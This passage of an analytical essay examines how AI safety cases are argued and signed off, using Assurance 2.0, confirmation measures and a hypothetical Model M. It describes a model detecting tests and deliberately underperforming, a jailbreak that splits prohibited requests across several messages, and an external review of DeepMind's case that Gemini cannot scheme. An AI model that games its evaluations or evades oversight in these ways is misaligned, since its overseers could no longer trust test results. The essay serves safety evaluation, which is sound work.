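Bloomfield and Rushby separate the "measured" claim from the "useful" one because people easily confuse them. For example, during the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, so the fuselage seemed to need armour most. One of the statisticians, Abraham Wald, realised that planes hit in the engines often hadn't come back, so the armour should go where the returning planes had the fewest holes.

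A step can also have a side-claim, which states what must be true for the step to work. For the substitution above, the catalogue must resemble what users ask, and M must not recognise the requests as tests. Bloomfield and Rushby want the smaller claims and the side-claim together to guarantee the larger claim. If they only make it likely, the argument has a gap that may hide a safety flaw.

The original criteria rule for M had a gap of this kind. It relied on an unwritten assumption that prohibited requests arrive in one message. If the assumption had been written down, a reviewer would have had a specific claim to challenge, though she would still have had to think of splitting a request across several messages.

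### When can the search for doubts stop?

Once evaluators have an argument, they look for defeaters. Some defeaters are reasons to think a claim is false, such as M's compliance with 2 of the 40 split requests. Others remove the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, if M recognised the catalogue requests as tests, its refusals are weak evidence of how it will respond to users. The developer must rebut each defeater, or show that the risk is negligible and accept it as a residual doubt.

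The search ends when the argument is "indefeasible", by which Bloomfield and Rushby mean that people have considered and countered credible objections so thoroughly that "we are confident none remain that could change the decision". Some doubts can remain. For example, the evaluators may not know why M refuses certain harmless chemistry questions, but the answer wouldn't affect whether they sign.

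The idea comes from attempts to define knowledge. Rushby (2017), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance*, starts from Plato's account of knowledge as justified true belief, which philosophers accepted for 2,300 years. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. For example, if you look at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago at three o'clock, you have good reason to believe it is three o'clock, but you are right only by luck.

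An evaluator can be lucky in the same way. M may have refused the catalogue requests only because it detected that they were tests, while the few users who send prohibited requests happen to word them in ways that also trigger refusals. The evaluator then correctly believes that M is within the limit, and 3,000 refusals look like a good reason to believe it, but she doesn't know it.

In 1969 Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed that a belief counts as knowledge only if no further truth would undermine its justification. If you read the time from a stopped clock, for example, the fact that it has stopped would undermine your justification for believing the time it shows. Nobody can check a belief against every truth, and Rushby (2020) accepts in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that full knowledge would require omniscience. Assurance 2.0 instead requires a belief to be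 so well justified that people expect no credible objection to overturn it.

Confidence is therefore still part of the criterion, although Laudan objected to making proof depend on how sure people are. His objection is weaker here because the evaluators must record the defeaters they considered and how they dealt with each, so someone who distrusts their confidence can read the record and add another defeater. The evaluators still have to judge which doubts are "credible", and Dei Vecchi would expect that judgment to vary with how bad a mistake would be.

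In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) say that confidence should depend on the number and severity of the defeaters that have been resolved. Other researchers have proposed simply reporting how many are resolved, such as 18 out of 20. Diemert and colleagues note that this doesn't specify how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. The count would also be easy to inflate, since a developer could raise it from 18 out of 20 to 98 out of 100 by listing and answering 80 trivial objections.

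A more basic difficulty is that nobody understands a language model as well as the method requires. Bloomfield and Rushby designed the method for systems such as flight controls, and they say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a language model can do after they have trained it. M's evaluators could follow every step of Assurance 2.0 and still be unable to say, in the full sense, that no credible doubt remains.

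### How much is a passed test worth?

An evaluator may be 98% confident in a claim after a test because she was already 97% confident before it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use confirmation measures, which indicate how strongly evidence supports a claim. One, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of the ratio of the claim's probability after the evidence to its probability before. Evidence that raises an evaluator's confidence from 50% to 90% scores 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm", while evidence that raises it from 97% to 98% scores only 0.004.

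Keynes's measure is less helpful at high levels of confidence. Evidence that raises confidence from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt but scores only 0.04. A sign-off needs a measure that compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim published one in 1952. With C for the claim and E for the evidence, it is:

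(P(E if C is true) − P(E if C is false)) / (P(E if C is true) + P(E if C is false))

The result lies between −1, for evidence that refutes the claim, and 1, for evidence that establishes it. Irrelevant evidence scores 0.

Suppose a safe system passes a test 95% of the time. If an unsafe system passes 5% of the time, a pass scores (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.90 as evidence of safety. If an unsafe system passes 60% of the time, a pass scores 0.35 / 1.55, or about 0.23. Someone who began with even odds that the system was safe would be 95% confident after a pass in the first case but only 61% confident in the second. The developer could report the same pass in both cases, so a criterion that requires only a pass leaves out the most important figure, which is how often unsafe systems pass.

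The probability that an unsafe system passes is usually the hardest of these figures to find. M's developer could estimate it from the share of the 20 deliberately weakened copies that pass. If one passes, the estimate is 5%, and if 12 pass, it is 60%. The developer could then require a score of at least, say, 0.8 before anyone relies on a pass. In the slides for Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance*, evidence must also cross a threshold before people accept a claim, but someone still has to choose that threshold.

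Confirmation measures also help evaluators decide which test to run next. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend evidence that would be surprising given what people have already seen, but expected if the claim is true. After M has refused 3,000 requests, nobody would be surprised if it refused 3,000 more of the same kind, whether or not it was safe. A failed attack by a new red team using its own methods would probably add more than another catalogue of similar requests.

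### Adding up doubts

A safety case contains many claims, and the doubts about them accumulate. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, and the evaluators are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 50%, if no two claims would be false together, to 95%, if one shared mistake is the only thing that could make any of them false.

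Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying the probabilities or adding the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, have given this up for general use, because the result is always low and hardly depends on what the argument is. They now choose a calculation according to why a claim has several parts:

| How the parts support the main claim | Calculation | Example |
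|---|---|---|
| Every step in a sequence must succeed | Multiply the confidences, or add the doubts | Ten steps at 95% give 60%, or 50% |
| Two independent methods check the same thing | Multiply the doubts | 95% and 90% give 99.5% |
| One method covers only what another already covers | Take the higher confidence | 95% and 90% give 95% |
| Each part covers a different situation | Average, weighted by each situation's share of the risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5% |

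This matches ordinary reasoning better, since a second independent check ought to make people more confident. But two of the report's worked examples give odd results. In one, testing makes people 95% confident that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code makes them 90% confident of it. The method combines these into 99.5%, then multiplies by the 90% confidence that the two checks are adequate and independent, which leaves about 89.5%. Someone who had only the tests would report 95%, so favourable extra evidence has lowered a figure that should have stayed at 95% even if the analysis added nothing.

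The weighted average can go wrong in the opposite direction. If the main claim is that a system copes with all three situations, its probability can't exceed the weakest part's 80%, because the claim is false whenever that part is false. The weighted average of 90.5% is the chance that the system copes with whichever situation arises. A developer who reported it as confidence in all three would overstate that confidence.

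### Counterexamples and newer methods

Other methods have similar problems. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 published proposals for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five used networks of conditional probabilities, five used theories of evidence that represent ignorance separately from disbelief, and two used something else. Graydon and Holloway altered the proposers' own examples and found that every method could give an implausible answer.

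Averaging confidence across hazards can hide a gap in the evidence. Suppose a safety case covers ten equally weighted hazards, and the evaluators are 99% confident about nine of them but have no evidence about the tenth. If they enter the tenth as 0%, the average is still about 89%. Someone who reads only that figure wouldn't know that the developer had ignored a hazard.

Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods fail because they use one number both to check whether an argument is sound and to measure how strong it is. Assurance 2.0 checks soundness first, so a case that omits a hazard would fail before anyone calculated a percentage. They say Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't work against their new method. The separation is sensible, but a sound argument can still get an unreasonable figure, as the example with the two checks shows.

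*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. With 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable observations, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. An ordinary probability would be 50% in both cases, even though the first evaluator needs more evidence and the second already has plenty on each side. The paper illustrates the method with a simple example, so nobody yet knows whether it leads to better decisions.

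The methods also require many small judgments. Diemert and Weber estimate that a case of about 350 parts typically requires 390 to 735, assuming that software fills in default settings for four out of five steps. Without defaults, one of the three methods would require more than 10,000. Defaults save time, but the final figure may then depend on weights that nobody considered for that particular case.

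### A cyber case and a case against scheming

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a template for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary abilities. They calculated that 95% confidence in a fragment with only seven components would require about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added the doubts.

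They doubted that anyone could reach such figures for claims about future events. Even 97% confidence in each component would give only about 81% confidence in the whole. Barrett and colleagues point out that these calculations assume every component is necessary, and that an argument with several independent lines of support might justify higher confidence.

They also tried using language models in place of a panel of experts so that others could reproduce the estimates. These estimates may still be inaccurate, since copies of the same model are likely to share mistakes. Their most practical finding was that trying to produce the numbers helped people improve the safety case, even though credible numbers were hard to obtain. They recommended that people from outside the company look for defeaters, and that developers first address those that could most weaken the argument.

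The following year, a team including Bloomfield did this for a real model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both enough awareness of its own situation and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

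The reviewers disputed that severe harm requires so much stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing such harm. But in July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. In both cases, access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks were enough to cause the damage without stealth.

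These examples weaken DeepMind's claim but don't refute it. Both were accidents, and oversight designed to catch sabotage might work differently. The Knight Capital loss was also below the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which they had to write because DeepMind hadn't supplied one. But CrowdStrike's update is estimated to have cost $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and a model trying to cause such damage might need to get only one bad change through.

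The reviewers then assessed DeepMind's tests. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in actual use. They reached the same verdicts on the equivalent claims about situational awareness. A model without these abilities would do badly on the tests, but so might a model that has them, if it deliberately underperformed or had worse tools than it would in real use.

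They expressed these judgments in words because the probabilities would have been too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence thought the exercise made them examine it properly but did not find the output directly useful. If the people applying the method can't put useful numbers into a confirmation measure, a rule requiring a score of 0.8 would be premature for this kind of evidence.

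The reviewers held DeepMind's paper to the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the paper to make one. They called it unusually explicit about its reasoning but still found problems that affect what the case can support. The review took six people about one day a week for three months and covered only one round of criticism. Anthropic released three models between early September and early November 2026, so a review at that pace would not have finished before the next model came out.

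### What the York critics would change

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, at the University of York, think many AI safety cases lack what made safety cases valuable in other industries. They argue that the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation, which developers cite to justify using them for AI, supports AI safety cases only if developers also adopt the methods used there. Engineers in those industries start the safety case when development begins, use it to decide what to build, and revise it until the system goes out of service.

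For an AI developer, this would mean recording why it changed the training data to limit the model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry, or why it rejected a design whose reasoning people couldn't follow. The York critics warn that a case written only after training can become "paper safety", a document produced to approve a decision already made.

The York critics also object that, in the cyber template Barrett and colleagues used, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence is enough. This is another example of the gap between a measured claim and a useful one. The critics also oppose turning arguments from safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to suit a particular system and change with it.

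That objection is hard to reconcile with stated criteria, which protect people only if a developer can't rewrite them when the results are disappointing. A possible compromise is to fix the criteria for one decision and review them before the next. The York critics make a stronger argument about timing, since a defeater is much easier to deal with before training than a week before release.

### Does the signer understand the case?

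A good safety case is of limited use if the person who signs it doesn't understand it. This risk is growing now that developers work under time pressure and can have AI systems write convincing documents. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) proposed requiring decision-makers to show their understanding.

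Each decision-maker would write a "personal understanding statement", a small safety case for the claim that she understands enough to make the decision. The statement would cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the choice of how to frame it. She would have to show that she can explain each of these, reason about it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it, and revise her view. She would also list what she does not understand and say whether it matters.

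For Model M, a colleague might ask the signer what would happen to the overall compliance rate if twice as many users split their requests. If she can't work it out, she probably took her 95% confidence from the people who briefed her. The proposal also gives intuition a role, without making it the standard of evidence, by treating unease as a reason to look for a defeater. A signer with a bad feeling about M would have to find out what was causing it.

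Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not tried them on real decision-makers. It is unknown whether people who pass make better decisions, or whether executives would simply learn the expected answers. A person who passes could also explain a weak argument perfectly and still sign off on it, because understanding an argument does not make it valid.

### A combined rule for Model M

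M's developer could combine criteria, defeaters and a signer's judgment in one rule. Here is an invented version:

1. An outside body sets the criteria before testing starts. M must pass the two original tests, and the catalogue test must first catch at least 19 of 20 deliberately weakened copies of M. The outside body can correct a faulty criterion, but it must publish its reasons and the developer must repeat the test.
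2. Anyone involved in the evaluation can file a defeater. The two original objections are already on the list. The developer answers each defeater in writing, and an independent reviewer decides whether the answer is good enough.
3. A named person signs only if M has met every criterion, the reviewer has accepted every answer, and she is at least 95% confident in the claim about M. If she refuses, she must write down the doubt that stops her. She can't waive a criterion.
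4. Anyone who disagrees with an approval can add a signed dissent, which stays in the file and goes to the company's board.
5. The approval expires after six months, or earlier if the developer changes M or someone finds a new kind of attack that works.

After the short red-team test, the signer must refuse to sign, however confident she and the evaluators are, and the developer must wait until the red team has had its other 16 days. If four days are enough for models like M, the developer can argue this to the outside body before the next evaluation.

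The split messages are harder. Suppose that M has met every criterion and the evaluator files her attack as a defeater. The developer replies with records of an earlier model, whose users split 20 of 5,000 prohibited requests, or 0.4%. M complied with 5% of the split requests in the evaluator's trial. If M's users split requests as often as the earlier model's users did, split requests would add 0.2 harmful answers per 1,000 prohibited requests. Even if M's true compliance rate for split requests were 17%, they would add about 0.7. The reviewer accepts the developer's reply.

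The evaluator points out that users will split more requests once they learn that splitting works. At M's 5% rate, split requests alone would put M over the limit if they became five times as common. The signer finds this plausible, puts her confidence at 80% and refuses to approve M. Another signer might think such a rise is unlikely within six months and approve M, with the evaluator's dissent in the file. The rule permits both decisions, but an outsider can see exactly what the signers disagree about.

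The developer can avoid relying on that forecast by adding the filter that reads whole conversations. It then repeats the original tests and also sends M 3,000 varied split requests. If M refuses them all, the number of users who split their requests no longer matters much. M's overall rate can exceed 1 in 1,000 only if its rate for split or for ordinary requests does, and a model over the limit on either would have less than a 5% chance of passing both tests. Others can check this answer to the signer's original doubt, but she must still consider whether M recognised the tests.

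People who trust expert judgment will say that the rule is too rigid. A signer who knows that a criterion is faulty, as many SWE-bench problems were, would still have to wait while the outside body corrects it and the developer repeats the test. During a security emergency, that delay could leave people without a model that would have helped them. The rule allows no exceptions even then, because a signer who could waive a criterion for a good reason could also waive one to meet a launch date.

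Those who prefer stated criteria will object that the hard case still depends on the signer's confidence. She might refuse a safe model out of excessive caution, or her employer might choose someone who never refuses. Requiring written reasons helps with excessive caution, because others can examine the doubt she names, but it doesn't help with a signer who always approves. The board could score her past forecasts, and it should worry if she has signed many releases over serious dissents, but a developer that wants a compliant signer can probably find one.

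The reviewer also has to decide when an answer is good enough, and no rule can make that decision mechanical. The rule also doesn't help against an attack that nobody thinks of until M is in use. The approval would lapse as soon as someone discovered the attack, but any dangerous instructions M had already given out would remain in circulation.
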